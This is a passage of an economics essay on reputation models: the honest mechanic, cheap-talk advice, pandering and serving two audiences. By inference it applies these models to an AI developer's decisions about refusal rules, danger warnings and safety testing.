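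If the diagnosis is wrong 5% of the time, an engine replacement that leaves the car running multiplies the odds of "bad" by about 1.05, and one that doesn't multiplies them by 20. From starting odds of 1 to 9, a single failed engine would be enough to end the business, and so would 57 successful ones in a row. A patient mechanic close to that limit would still rather do a tune-up, so the backward argument still holds. Good information about results makes the total collapse depend on an even more remote sequence of events, but doesn't remove it from the theory.

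The mechanic's expertise isn't essential either. Ely and colleagues describe a teacher who knows nothing about the students' needs that they don't know themselves. The teacher can teach well or badly, and can collect student evaluations honestly or rig them. If evaluations are honest, good teaching gets a good score 90% of the time and bad teaching 10% of the time. Rigging guarantees a good score. Students stop enrolling after a run of poor scores, so a good teacher near that point is tempted to rig the next evaluation. But a teacher who plans to rig it has no reason to teach well, so students who expect this don't enrol. In a related model by Stephen Morris, an adviser gives bad advice in order to be trusted later.

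### What could rescue the honest firm

In the one-audience models, a small chance that the firm was a committed good type was enough to guarantee a patient firm a good payoff. The same device might help the mechanic. Suppose some mechanics always do the right repair and never think about their reputation. If motorists give this *always-right* type a probability of more than (w − u)/(u + w), or 1/3 in the example, they will hire even if they expect every other mechanic to do the wrong repair half the time. An honest mechanic who does care about reputation can then do a tune-up on the first car, whatever it needs, and all motorists will trust that mechanic from then on. At δ = 0.9, this gives the mechanic an average payoff of at least 0.85 a period.

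Below 1/3, the answer depends on how common the bad type is. When both types are rare, the always-right type has to be far more likely than the bad one to undo the result, and the required ratio grows without limit as both become rarer. This is because each new engine halves the odds of "always right" against "bad". Suppose the chance of a bad mechanic is one in a thousand and the always-right type is ten times as common. It takes 11 engines in a row to drive motorists away, and by then the always-right type is only about 1/200 as likely as the bad one, so the chance of having found one does little to reassure them.

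Giving customers money can work better. A public gift to each customer worth at least 0.5 makes up for the loss a motorist expects from a mechanic who always does tune-ups. Ely and colleagues show that if the mechanic can make such a gift, there is an equilibrium in which the honest mechanic pays once, proves their honesty, and keeps their customers afterwards. A smaller gift makes no difference. However, the bad mechanic in this example never gives money away, and a real dishonest mechanic might find the gift a good investment.

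Ely and Välimäki showed that the losses can also be avoided if all parties, including customers, have long-run objectives. Suppose a taxi company brings all its cars to the mechanic who has just replaced four engines. If it brings in a fifth car, it expects to lose 0.5 on that visit, since an honest mechanic will now do a tune-up whatever the car needs. But there is a 36% chance that the mechanic is honest, in which case the company will find out and gain 1 on every later visit. At δ = 0.9, that chance is worth 0.36 × 9 = 3.24 today, so the company brings the car in and the backward argument fails at its first step.

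A long relationship doesn't always solve the problem, though. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell model a client who repeatedly decides whether to keep using an expert. They find that the expert's concern for reputation can still be "exceedingly strong" unless the two coordinate on very inefficient behaviour. Their expert, good or bad, only wants to keep the job as long as possible, while the honest mechanic also cares about the car.

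A short memory can also help, so a longer public record does not always improve conduct. If motorists see only the last four repairs, the worst possible record is four engine replacements, which leaves μ at 0.64. They always hire, so an honest mechanic loses no business by doing the right repair and does it every time. How short the memory has to be depends on how suspicious motorists were at the start. At an initial μ of 0.3, a third engine replacement would drive them away, so they could remember only the last two repairs.

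### Laboratory and field evidence

Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, tested these ideas in a laboratory. A long-run player met a series of short-run players, and the experimenters varied whether the short-run players could see the long-run player's past choices. A reputation could help the long-run player in some cases and hurt in others. In the results, reputation seldom hurt, and it helped less than the theory predicts. When protecting a reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, that concern influenced choices much more.

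The theory can account for some of this. The honest mechanic already minds a needless repair as much as the motorist does, and one with a stronger conscience would give in only if more patient. If a needless repair felt to the mechanic like a loss of 10 instead of 2, the cutoff for δ would rise from 0.75 to about 0.92. But the theory still predicts that a patient enough mechanic will give in, and the players in the laboratory mostly didn't.

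People also behave honestly in markets where they have little reputation to protect. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) surveys research on goods and services whose buyers can't tell what quality they need. It describes an experiment the two ran with colleagues, in which undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides in Athens. The drivers had about 14,000 competitors and almost no chance of meeting the same passenger again, yet they overcharged passengers who spoke English on only 23% of rides and Greek speakers on 6%.

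The best-known field study of car repair is less encouraging about garages. For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), Schneider loosened a battery cable and drained some of the coolant in a used Subaru, then took it to garages. According to Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), he told each garage that the car sometimes failed to start and asked for a thorough inspection. Of 40 garages, 27 found the loose cable, 11 mentioned the low coolant, and 10 recommended expensive repairs that the car plainly didn't need, such as a new starter motor.

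Schneider also compared visits in which the customer seemed to be passing through with matched visits in which the customer seemed likely to come back. The prospect of repeat business didn't significantly improve the garages' work. This counts against the hopeful view of reputation, but it isn't evidence for the theory of bad reputation. Ely and Välimäki's honest mechanic goes wrong by withholding an expensive repair that the car needs. Schneider's car needed only cheap repairs, so a garage afraid of looking greedy had no such repair to withhold. Testing the theory would require taking a car with a failing engine to garages that had recently recommended a lot of new engines and to garages that hadn't.

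Rasch and Waibel, by contrast, used data from Germany's automobile association, which regularly checks garages, and found that those with little concern for their reputation had more incentive to overcharge. This is the usual disciplining effect of reputation in the one-audience models.

The closest evidence for the mechanism comes from vehicle emission inspections in California, where an honest inspector has to fail some cars. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Demand also responded to a firm's overall failure rate, so failing one motorist could lose the firm business from others. Inspectors therefore had a reason to pass cars that should have failed. However, these motorists probably wanted a pass whether or not they deserved it, while the motorists in the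 model want an honest answer and leave only because they doubt they are getting one.

Together, these studies give some support to the idea that customers punish experts for unwelcome decisions that may be correct. None of them shows a market of honest experts and willing customers collapsing as the theorem predicts. For a real firm, it makes more sense to look for distorted decisions than for customers who stay away.

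### From one audience to two: relaxing a safeguard

The mechanic has only one audience, and its members all want the same thing, so a better reputation never loses the mechanic any business. The sum in the first step would therefore have shown no problem, which means that a firm can pass that step and still fail this one.

An AI developer could face a similar problem when it reviews its safeguards, though this is an inference from the mechanic model, which is not about AI. Suppose the company that sells the diagnostic assistant reviews one of its refusal rules every quarter. Half of these rules are overbroad. They block ordinary clinical questions without preventing any harm, and the company should relax them. The other half are sound and should stay. Outsiders see each decision but can't tell whether it was right.

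Hospitals think there is a 10% chance that the company is reckless and would relax every rule it reviewed. If they are the only customers, and the gains and losses are the same as the motorists', relaxing a rule has the same effect as replacing an engine. After four relaxations in a row, an honest company would keep a fifth rule that it knew to be overbroad. If the only customers are instead research laboratories, which fear that the company is rigid and would never relax a rule, keeping a rule makes the company look bad. After keeping enough rules, an honest company would relax one that it knew to be sound. Bad reputation can therefore make a developer too cautious or too lax, depending on which type its customers fear.

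The extreme outcome, in which nobody buys, seems unlikely for AI developers. A hospital chain or government department that expects to buy for years is more like the taxi company than the passing motorist. And if four out of five rules are sound, hospitals would buy even from a company certain to keep the first rule it reviewed. In that version of the model, an honest company at δ = 0.9 keeps the first rule whatever the review finds, which proves that it isn't reckless, and then decides every later case on the merits. The harm is at most one overbroad rule that stays in place longer than it should.

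Now let the company serve both hospitals and laboratories, with half the rules overbroad as before. The hospitals fear only that the company is reckless, the laboratories fear only that it is rigid, and both see every decision. Whatever an honest company decides makes one audience more suspicious but clears it with the other. Relaxing a rule proves to the laboratories that the company isn't rigid, and keeping one proves to the hospitals that it isn't reckless. After the first review, one audience is therefore sure that the company is honest and keeps buying.

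The mechanic failed because nobody could see any further repairs once the customers had left. Here, suppose five relaxations in a row drive the hospitals away. The laboratories still buy, so the reviews continue in public. When a rule next turns out to be sound, the company keeps it, and the hospitals see this and return. If their business is worth 1 a quarter, their absence costs the company about 1.64 at δ = 0.9, and never more than 2 however patient the company is. Keeping an overbroad fifth rule to stop them leaving would cost 3 on the hospitals' account alone, since the company would lose 2 instead of gaining 1. An honest company therefore does best by deciding each case on its merits, and both audiences can rely on it to do so.

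The second audience can't provide this protection if it is too small. While the hospitals are away, the company could win them back sooner by keeping an overbroad rule, at the laboratories' expense. At δ = 0.9, this is worth doing if the hospitals' business is worth more than about 1.8 times the laboratories'. The laboratories would foresee this and leave too, and with both audiences gone, the company's decisions would no longer be visible.

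The protection also depends on what the laboratories fear and want. If they worried about recklessness as much as the hospitals do, the same run of relaxations would drive both audiences away. If they wanted fewer safeguards, sound or not, they would be opposed to the hospitals in the sense of the first step, and the company would have to weigh one audience's payments against the other's. If each audience saw only the decisions that affected its own version of the product, neither could learn from the company's dealings with the other, and the company would face the mechanic's problem with each audience separately.

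## Third step: check whether candid statements cost the speaker trust

A company builds its reputation through what it says as well as what it does. For example, a bank tells clients which shares to buy, and an AI developer tells governments how dangerous its new model is. Listeners usually can't check such a statement when they hear it, but they can ask why the speaker made it. If a biased speaker would have said the same thing, an honest speaker loses trust by saying it, even if it is true.

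### Morris's advice game

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) contains the standard model of this problem. In one of its illustrations, an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset, which is equally likely to do well (state 1) or badly (state 0). A financial advisor receives a signal about the state, which is right with probability γ, a number between ½ and 1. The advisor then says "1", meaning buy, or "0", meaning don't. Both messages are free to send, and the advisor can't prove what the signal was. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. The investor chooses an amount a, and both see how the asset does. The two then play again with a new asset.

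The investor's loss in each period is (a − state)², so the investor does best by setting a equal to the probability they assign to state 1. A good advisor also wants to minimize this loss. A biased advisor, who may be trying to offload stock, wants a to be as high as possible in either state. As before, λ is the advisor's reputation for being good.

In the last period there is no future trust to protect. The good advisor reports the signal and the biased one says "1" whatever the signal was. After "0", the investor knows that the advisor is good and invests 1 − γ. After "1", the investor invests

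(1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ).

At γ = 0.9, this comes to 0.9 if λ = 1, about 0.77 if λ = 0.8, and 0.5 if λ = 0. A good advisor therefore has a reason to want a good reputation, even without vanity or higher pay, because the investor will make better use of the advice.

Now take the first period, with λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the good advisor reports truthfully and the biased one always says "1". Bayes' rule gives these reputations for the second period:

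| Advice | Asset then does well | Asset then does badly |
|---|---|---|
| "1" (buy) | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| "0" (don't buy) | 1 | 1 |

Advice to buy lowers the advisor's reputation even when it proves right. If the asset does well, a good advisor would have recommended it 90% of the time and a biased one 100% of the time, so λ falls from 0.8 to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.2), or 0.78. Advice not to buy proves that the advisor is good, even if the asset then does well, because a biased advisor would never have given it.

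The figures assume that the biased advisor gives the second period at most about 2.1 times the weight of the first. A more patient biased advisor would sometimes report a bad signal honestly, so "0" would no longer prove that the advisor is unbiased. But Morris shows that in every equilibrium in which messages carry information, "1" lowers the advisor's reputation and "0" raises it, whatever the asset does later.

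### From a small temptation to babbling

A good advisor receives a signal that the asset will do well. The investor puts in 0.77 if the advisor tells the truth and 0.1 if the advisor falsely reports "0". The lie raises the expected loss in this period by about 0.62. Telling the truth damages the advisor's reputation, but this raises the expected loss in the next period by only about 0.015. Despite the reputations in the table, a good advisor in this example does better by lying only if the second period matters more than 42 times as much as the first.

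However, the figure of 42 applies only if the investor expects the truth. Suppose the investor expects a good advisor with a good signal to say "buy" only half the time. "Don't buy" is then weaker evidence against the asset, so the investor puts in 0.37 and a lie does less harm. A correct "buy" also now lowers the advisor's reputation to 0.64. The advisor does better by lying once the second period matters about 9 times as much as the first. An advisor who gives it 20 times the weight would therefore tell the truth to an investor who expected the truth, but lie to one who expected it only half the time.

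Morris proves that if the advisor cares enough about the future, the only equilibrium left is *babbling*, in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. Babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, since nobody has a reason to choose words carefully for a listener who ignores them. Suppose messages still carried some information. A good advisor who cares this much about the future would give up saying "1" if "0" brought any noticeable gain in trust. So the gain must be tiny, which means that good and biased advisors say "1" almost equally often. But then a biased advisor can say "1" every time while losing almost no trust, and will do so because "1" still raises the investment. Good advisors get bad signals half the time and don't say "1" then, so the two types can't be saying it almost equally often.

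A longer relationship doesn't necessarily help. Morris gives an example of an infinitely repeated game in which no informative equilibrium exists, however patient the good advisor is and however impatient the biased one is.

His result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for a firm. If the advisor had perfect information, or could prove afterwards what the signal had been, the listener could punish lies, and concern for reputation could make the advisor tell the truth. An advisor who values truthfulness for its own sake is also more likely to stay candid. The result also requires the listener to fear a bias in a known direction. If the bad advisor instead wanted the listener to be wrong in both states, telling the truth would never make a good advisor look bad.

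### What the listener gains and loses

To see whether the investor should keep track of the advisor's record, Morris compares the game with one in which a new investor, who hasn't seen the first period, makes the second decision. He finds that keeping track has three effects. A biased advisor with a record to protect may sometimes give honest advice (the *discipline* effect), and the investor learns something about which type the advisor is (the *sorting* effect). But a good advisor may lie (the *political correctness* effect).

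Any of the three can dominate. In the example, a truthful good advisor keeps the investor's expected loss at 0.143 a period, compared with 0.25 without advice. If the investor remembers the first period, sorting lowers the second-period loss to 0.135. When the second period has 40 times the weight of the first, this improvement is worth 0.34 in first-period units. If the players are babbling, the investor's first-period loss is 0.107 higher and the investor learns nothing about the advisor. If the biased advisor were more patient, the discipline effect would add to the gain from sorting.

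Morris notes that babbling is certain only when today's decision matters little compared with later ones, so reputation does its damage where it matters least. This is less reassuring for a firm, because Morris's good advisor weighs the two periods exactly as the listener does, while a firm weighs them by its own earnings. The two main results hold whatever the reason for wanting a reputation, so a firm that wants to be hired again could keep quiet about something very important to its client.

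### Leaders who know more than voters

Politicians face a similar temptation to *pander*, which means choosing what an audience already believes is right over what the politician's own information supports. *Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) models an executive who wants re-election and whose competence voters are unsure about.

A simplified example shows how pandering arises. Suppose voters think that a popular policy has a 60% chance of being right. Able leaders always know which policy is right, less able ones judge correctly 70% of the time, and half of all leaders are able. If all leaders follow their own judgment, able leaders choose the popular policy 60% of the time and less able ones choose it 54% of the time. Choosing it raises voters' estimate of the chance that a leader is able from 50% to 53%, and choosing the unpopular policy lowers it to 47%.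 If voters find out before the election which policy was right, their estimate becomes 59% for a leader who chose correctly and zero for one who didn't.

Against a challenger with a 0.5 chance of being able, the popular policy wins the election unless voters learn that it was wrong. A less able leader whose own judgment favours the unpopular policy thinks it has a 61% chance of being right, but will still choose the popular one unless voters have more than an 82% chance of finding out in time. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), in an article on this research, put the advice to such a leader as "When in doubt, do the popular thing." (Not all of them can take it. If every less able leader chose the popular policy, an unpopular choice would prove that a leader was able.)

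The temptation disappears if the race isn't close. The leader beats a challenger at 0.4 with either policy unless that policy turns out to be wrong, and beats a challenger at 0.55 only if the policy is proved right. In both cases, the leader's best choice is the policy more likely to be right. This fits Canes-Wrone and Shotts's study of American presidents. Presidents with approval ratings well above or well below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*.

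Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, asked when officials should have to face re-election at all. In their model, officials know which act is right, but some don't share the voters' preferences. Whoever is in office makes one decision in each of two periods. The table applies their formulas to a case where the popular act is right 70% of the time and 80% of officials share the voters' preferences.

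| Who decides | Expected right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.4 |
| An official whom voters can't remove | 1.6 |
| An elected official who mainly wants to stay in office, with no news of results before the election | 1.5 |
| An elected official who mainly cares about policy, with no news of results | 1.66 |
| An elected official who mainly wants to stay in office, with fast news of results | 1.8 |

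If voters don't learn the results of a decision before the election, officials who mainly want to stay in office all choose the popular act in the first period. Voters learn nothing about these officials, and a referendum would have produced the same choice. Officials who mainly care about policy do what they prefer, and the election removes some of those who disagree with the voters. If voters do learn the results in time, even officials who disagree with them choose the right act in the first period, because they would lose their jobs for choosing the wrong one.

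How quickly voters must learn the result of a decision to prevent pandering depends on how much officials want to stay in office. Suppose officials value a second term twice as much as getting their way in the first. Then all officials can pander only if voters have at most a one-in-four chance of learning the result before the election. Once the chance is above one in two, every official chooses the right act.

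Pandering also weakens the incentive to find out which act is best. Maskin and Tirole show that when this information is expensive, an official facing re-election is less likely to pay for it than one whom voters can't remove. The official facing re-election may pay for opinion polls instead.

### When the unpopular statement earns trust

In Morris's game, good advisors lie only by avoiding the suspicious message. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, show that an expert may also make an unpopular statement without believing it. They add a third period to the game and a third type of expert, who always tells the truth. A biased expert may now report state 0 truthfully, against its own immediate interest, to pass for the truthful type. If biased experts want this badly enough, a false "1" is more likely to come from an unbiased expert than from a biased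 one. The unbiased expert may then say "1" while knowing it to be false, accepting a worse decision now to be trusted later.

This can't happen with only two periods. The truthful and the unbiased expert would both report honestly in the last one, so an expert would gain nothing by proving they were unbiased rather than merely truthful. With three periods, the false statement can even benefit the listener by revealing earlier which experts are biased. Still, a listener can't treat bluntness as proof of candour when the speaker has a long career ahead.

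Admitting to a disagreement can also win support. In *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, Kartik and Van Weelden (2017) ask why candidates admit to views that most voters don't share when they could claim to agree without penalty. In their model, the winner learns after the election which of two policies suits the circumstances. Some candidates share the voter's preferences, and others lean towards one policy, such as the higher of two spending levels. If the voter isn't sure which kind of politician is in office, both kinds choose the lower level too often to appear to share the voter's preferences.

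When politicians care enough about how they look, the voter does better with one who is openly biased. That politician doesn't need to appear to agree with the voter and so responds to the facts. In Kartik and Van Weelden's phrase, "a known devil may be better than an unknown angel". There is then an equilibrium in which candidates who share the voter's preferences always say so, while the others sometimes claim to and sometimes admit that they don't. The voter is willing to elect either a candidate who admits a bias or one who claims to agree.

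This requires a bias that does less harm than constant pandering would, a condition easily met with the numbers behind Kartik and Van Weelden's graphs. Compared with the ideal policy, the voter loses only about 0.002 under the openly biased politician, about 36 under one who always chooses the lower level, and about 0.2 under one who always chooses the higher level. With these numbers, no bias towards the higher level, however large, could reverse the ranking. A large bias could reverse it only if the lower level were the better choice on average. Candidates must also value winning at least as much as a good reputation afterwards.

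Morris's advisor could not gain from the same admission, because an investor who knows an advisor is biased will ignore the advice, but a politician known to be biased still makes decisions that depend on the facts. So a firm has more to gain from admitting a bias if its audience relies on it to act well than if the audience only wants information.

### Evidence from two campuses

Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, measured how much information people lose when speakers worry about how others see them. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on subjects such as Confederate statues, preferred pronouns and reparations for slavery. He promised one group complete anonymity and hinted to the other that fellow participants might see their answers and names.

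Answers in the second group were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to what students thought was socially acceptable on campus. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, so the gap between them and liberals was one and a half times as large in private as in public. Braghieri also found that public answers were 25% to 50% less informative than private ones about students' backgrounds and about choices they made for real rewards.

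Braghieri's published version (2024) reaches the same main conclusions. It adds students at the University of California, San Diego. According to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, it estimates the loss at 30% to 50%. A separate group of students was asked to work out what their peers really thought. These students tended to take public statements at face value unless the researchers drew attention to the pressure to look acceptable.

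The experiments found a substantial loss of information but nothing close to babbling. They don't specifically test Morris's mechanism, because the students were stating their own opinions, not advising anyone. In Braghieri's model, listeners could correct for the distortion if all speakers shifted their answers by the same amount. Listeners lose information because some speakers care more than others about looking acceptable, and listeners can't tell which ones.

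### Changing what listeners know about experts

Several theorists in 2026 studied how an audience could get more honest reports from experts. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel of experts who have to judge, for example, whether a chemical is safe. Each expert has a conflict of interest that favours one answer, and also wants a reputation for ability. The experts file sealed reports under their own names. An auditor then publishes each expert's conflict, only the number of conflicts in each direction, or nothing about the conflicts.

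In a large panel where almost every expert reports in line with their own interest, the reputational reward for following the evidence instead depends on what is published about conflicts of interest. Compared with naming each expert's conflict, the reward is four times as large if nothing is published and five times as large if only the count of experts with each conflict is published. Naming an expert's conflict gives that expert an excuse, because the audience attributes a self-serving report to the conflict rather than to poor judgment. Publishing nothing removes the excuse. Publishing the count increases the reward further, because a rare report that goes against the expected pattern changes the audience's view of who probably has which conflict. For a given set of reports, outsiders also learn as much about whether the chemical is safe from the count as they would from the full list.

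Lukyanov and Salakhov mention panels on contested technologies as a natural use. But publishing only a count hides nothing if outsiders can already infer each expert's conflict from public affiliations, as they often could with employees of well-known AI companies.

Another remedy is to let the listener choose among experts. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) shows that this can undo experts' tendency to slant their reports towards what the listener already believes.

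Both remedies assume that the experts have formed a view. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) models groups whose members may stop forming their own judgments. Members take questions about established practice as a sign of opposition when few people ask them and as ordinary diligence when many do, so the wish for approval can either sustain a culture of questioning or prevent one from forming. Protecting dissenters immediately brings out judgments people have already formed, but a group that has lost the habit of questioning can rebuild it only as fast as its members reconsider their habits or new members replace them. A company in that state would have few candid warnings to give, even if giving them did not reduce trust in it.

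### When an AI developer warns about its own models

Suppose an AI developer tests a new model and publishes either a warning or a reassurance. The tests are right 90% of the time, and later events show whether the model was dangerous. The rest of this section is an inference from Morris's game, which isn't about AI.

Some listeners suspect that the developer hides dangers to protect its sales. If they are right, it would never publish a warning, so a warning proves to them that it is honest. Others suspect that it exaggerates dangers, either to make its product sound powerful or to bring about regulation that would burden smaller rivals. To them, a warning is what such a developer would publish whatever its tests found. If each audience starts with a 0.8 chance that the developer is honest, and each fears only one kind of dishonesty, Morris's formulas give:

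| Statement | Trust among those who suspect concealment | Trust among those who suspect hype |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that proves right | 1 | 0.78 |
| Warning that proves wrong | 1 | 0.29 |
| Reassurance that proves right | 0.78 | 1 |
| Reassurance that proves wrong | 0.29 | 1 |

If only the second audience mattered, an honest developer that had found a danger would gain trust by hiding it. Its expected reputation with that audience would be 0.27 lower after an honest warning than after a false reassurance. But the false reassurance would probably come to light, and it would leave the developer's expected reputation with the first audience 0.66 lower than a warning would. If the developer values both audiences' trust equally, it does better to warn. By the same arithmetic, a developer whose tests show no danger does better to say so.

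In this example, the developer stays candid as long as neither audience's trust is worth more than about 2.5 times the other's. This holds even if the developer doesn't care about the truth at all, and the range is wider if it does. If the trust of those who suspect hype is worth three times as much, a developer that cares only about its reputation will reassure everybody whatever it finds, and listeners who expect this will learn nothing from its reassurances.

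The protection gets much weaker if listeners can't find out who was right. With tests that are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls from 2.5 to about 1.05. If the truth never comes out, the speaker stays candid only if the two audiences' trust is worth exactly the same to it. This is a problem for the most useful warnings, because if a developer announces a danger and then fixes it, nothing bad happens, and people who suspect hype may count the warning as wrong.

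A single audience may also hold both suspicions. Morris points out that a good advisor can then always tell the truth in equilibrium. If listeners think the developer has an 80% chance of being honest, a 10% chance of always warning and a 10% chance of always reassuring, the developer's reputation for honesty rises to 88% when its statement proves right and falls to 44% when it proves wrong, whether it warns or reassures.

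But Morris adds that this holds only when there are two possible messages. With more, speakers choose messages near the middle to avoid sounding like either extreme. A developer that rates danger on a five-point scale might therefore publish a "moderate" rating whether its tests showed a model to be harmless or very dangerous. Researchers could look for this by comparing published ratings with internal test results.

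The two pulls don't offset each other if both audiences suspect hype or if customers dislike warnings. A hospital might believe a warning and still buy less because the warning frightens its patients. That lost income belongs in the sum of payments from the first step, and more trust won't recover it. If the problem is suspicion, the developer can publish tests that outsiders can rerun. Audiences then don't have to rely on the developer's word alone, which removes most of the reason to distrust an honest warning.

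## Fourth step: establish which audience sees which act

In the first step, the company behind the diagnostic assistant sold everybody the same version, so it couldn't run its safety tests for the hospitals and skip them for the start-ups. Many firms can treat customers differently, by negotiating contracts one by one or shipping different versions of a product. Whether they gain by it depends on what each audience sees. Under *common observation*, every audience sees every act, while under *separate observation*, each audience sees only the acts directed at it.

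*(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014) presents the central model of this difference, in which a firm repeatedly serves two opposed audiences. If both audiences see everything, the firm earns at least as much as it would without reputational concerns, and sometimes more. If each audience sees only the firm's actions toward it, the firm never earns more than that baseline and often earns less. The formulas below come from an earlier version, Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013), whose example is a manager who answers to a finance director and a marketing director.

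### Two editions and two kinds of company

Suppose each monthly update of the diagnostic assistant now comes in a hospital edition and a start-up edition. For each edition, the company can run full tests, which the hospitals like best, no tests, which the start-ups like best, or short tests as a compromise. Both audiences care about both editions, because the hospitals treat many patients whom the start-ups diagnosed first, and the start-ups often have to wait until the hospital edition has caught up with theirs.

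For each edition, an audience pays 1 if it expects its favourite treatment, m if it expects short tests, and nothing if it expects the other audience's favourite. So the hospitals pay 2 if they expect full tests on both editions, 2m if they expect short tests on both, and 1 if they expect full tests on one and none on the other.

The company is either careful or fast. A careful company has built its whole process around full tests, so they cost it nothing extra, but skipping them costs it C per edition, perhaps because its engineers resist. A fast company can skip the tests at no cost, but running them in full costs it C per edition. Short tests cost either type c per edition, which is no more than C. Both audiences initially believe the company is careful with probability λ. Both types weigh costs against income, so the basic model contains no commitment type.

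The worked case uses m = 0.8, c = 0.3, C = 0.8 and δ = 0.9.

If there were only one month, each type would do what comes naturally to it, which we call *plain conduct*. The hospitals would pay 2λ and the start-ups 2(1 − λ), so the company would earn 2 in total whatever its reputation. This is the exact case of collapse from the first step. Any gain or loss from reputation in the longer game must come from what the audiences expect the company to do in later months.

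### When everyone sees both editions

Suppose both audiences expect short tests on both editions, whichever type the company is. Each audience pays 1.6, the tests cost 0.6, and the company keeps 2.6 a month. Because the two types act alike, the audiences learn nothing about the company's type and λ does not change.

A careful company could save 0.6 this month by running full tests on both editions instead. But everybody would then know its type. A company with a known type has nothing left to prove, so from next month it would do what comes naturally and earn 2 from the hospitals and nothing from the start-ups. That is 0.6 a month less than it earns by compromising, a loss worth 5.4 today. A fast company faces the same choice with the audiences swapped. In symbols, compromise holds if

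δ(4m − 2c − 2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2c,

which simplifies to

c ≤ δ(2m − 1).

Here the limit on c is 0.54, well above the actual cost of 0.3. A company with δ as low as 0.5 would still compromise. But m has to be more than 1/2, so each audience must value short tests at more than the midpoint between what it likes best and what it likes least. If m is 1/2 or less, no company will compromise, however patient it is.

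A company can't keep catering to both audiences if both see how it tests each edition. Suppose the audiences expect full tests on the hospital edition and none on the start-up edition. Each audience gets the testing it wants on one edition and pays 1, so the company takes in 2. Whichever type the company is, one of the two acts goes against its own preference and costs it 0.8, which leaves 1.2. A careful company that switched to full tests on both editions would save 0.8 immediately and then earn 2 a month as a company known to be careful, so it would switch at any C above zero.

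The two types also won't both devote themselves to the same audience. If both ran full tests on everything, the hospitals would pay 2 and the start-ups nothing. A fast company would then be spending 1.6 a month to earn the same amount the start-ups would pay it for being fast. This result depends on the two audiences being equally valuable. If the start-ups pay only a fraction α of what the hospitals pay, then by the same steps a fast company will run full tests on everything as long as C ≤ δ(1 − α). This is the first step's condition, c ≤ δ(p − q), with 1 and α in place of p and q. At C = 0.8, it holds only if α is at most 0.11.

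Plain conduct is always an equilibrium under common observation. If the audiences expect it, the company's first act reveals its type, and neither type gains by giving up earnings to look like the other, since both earn 2. Common observation therefore makes compromise possible but doesn't guarantee it, and a company and its audiences could stay at 2 a month even when 2.6 was possible.

Commitment types can help here. If the audiences think the company might be a type that always runs short tests, a patient enough company can secure close to 2.6 a month by imitating that type. A firm with a single audience gets the same guarantee from imitation.

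### When each audience sees only its own edition

Now suppose the hospitals see only how the company treats the hospital edition, and the start-ups see only how it treats the start-up edition. Each group still cares about both editions, and it pays according to how it expects the company to treat the one it can't see.

Companies wouldn't stick to a compromise. Suppose everybody expects short tests on both editions, and a careful company runs full tests on the hospital edition instead. This saves it 0.3, and the hospitals conclude that it is careful and raise their payment from 1.6 to 2. The start-ups don't notice the change and go on paying 1.6. As long as the company keeps running short tests on the start-up edition, it earns 3.3 a month instead of 2.6, so every careful company would do this. Short tests on the hospital edition would then be a sign of a fast company. A fast company wouldn't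 pay 0.3 to reveal that it is fast when it could do so for free by skipping the tests, so nobody runs short tests on the hospital edition. The same argument, with the types swapped, rules them out on the start-up edition.

Plain conduct is also hard to keep up. Suppose the hospitals expect it. When they see full tests on their own edition, they conclude that the company is careful, assume that it tests the other edition fully too, and pay 2. A careful company can exploit this by skipping the tests on the start-up edition for one month, at a cost of 0.8. The start-ups conclude that it is fast. From then on both audiences pay 2, each convinced that the company is its own kind. The extra 2 a month is worth 18 today, so plain conduct survives only if

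C ≥ 2δ/(1 − δ).

The limit is this high because Bar-Isaac and Deb assume that an audience never changes its mind once it is certain, so a single month of pretence is enough. If the start-ups stayed alert, the company would have to bear C every month to gain the extra 2 a month later. The condition would then be C ≥ 2δ, which is C ≥ 1.8 in the example, and plain conduct would still fail.

That leaves catering to both. Each audience pays 1 and the company keeps 1.2. A careful company that stopped skipping the tests on the start-up edition would save 0.8 this month. The start-ups would see this and stop paying. The hospitals wouldn't see it, so they would still pay 1. The company would earn 1 a month from then on, 0.2 less than before, and this loss is worth 1.8 today. So it keeps catering. In general, it spends C this month to keep a payment of 1 next month, and catering holds if

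C ≤ δ.

This applies the condition for a firm with one audience, c ≤ δp, to each audience separately. The table gives the results for the worked case.

| Pattern | What the company does | Monthly earnings | Common observation | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conduct | Careful type: full tests on both editions. Fast type: none on either | 2 | Always possible | Needs C ≥ 18 |
| Full compromise | Both types: short tests on both editions | 2.6 | Possible if c ≤ 0.54 | Impossible |
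| Catering to both | Both types: full tests for hospitals, none for start-ups | 1.2 | Impossible | Possible if C ≤ 0.9 |

Under common observation, the company can also compromise on one edition and cater on the other if c + C ≤ δ(2m − 1). That condition fails here, and even if it held, the company would earn less than from full compromise. Under separate observation, both types can please one audience while acting naturally towards the other, but only if δ is below 1/2.

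When δ = 0.9 and C is between 0.9 and 18, no pattern without randomising is an equilibrium under separate observation, so the model gives no clear prediction for the firm.

Patience usually supports good conduct, but it is harmful under separate observation. In the example, plain conduct would continue if δ, the weight the company puts on next month, were below about 0.29. A company that impatient would earn 2 a month, while the patient one earns 1.2.

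### Why catering defeats itself

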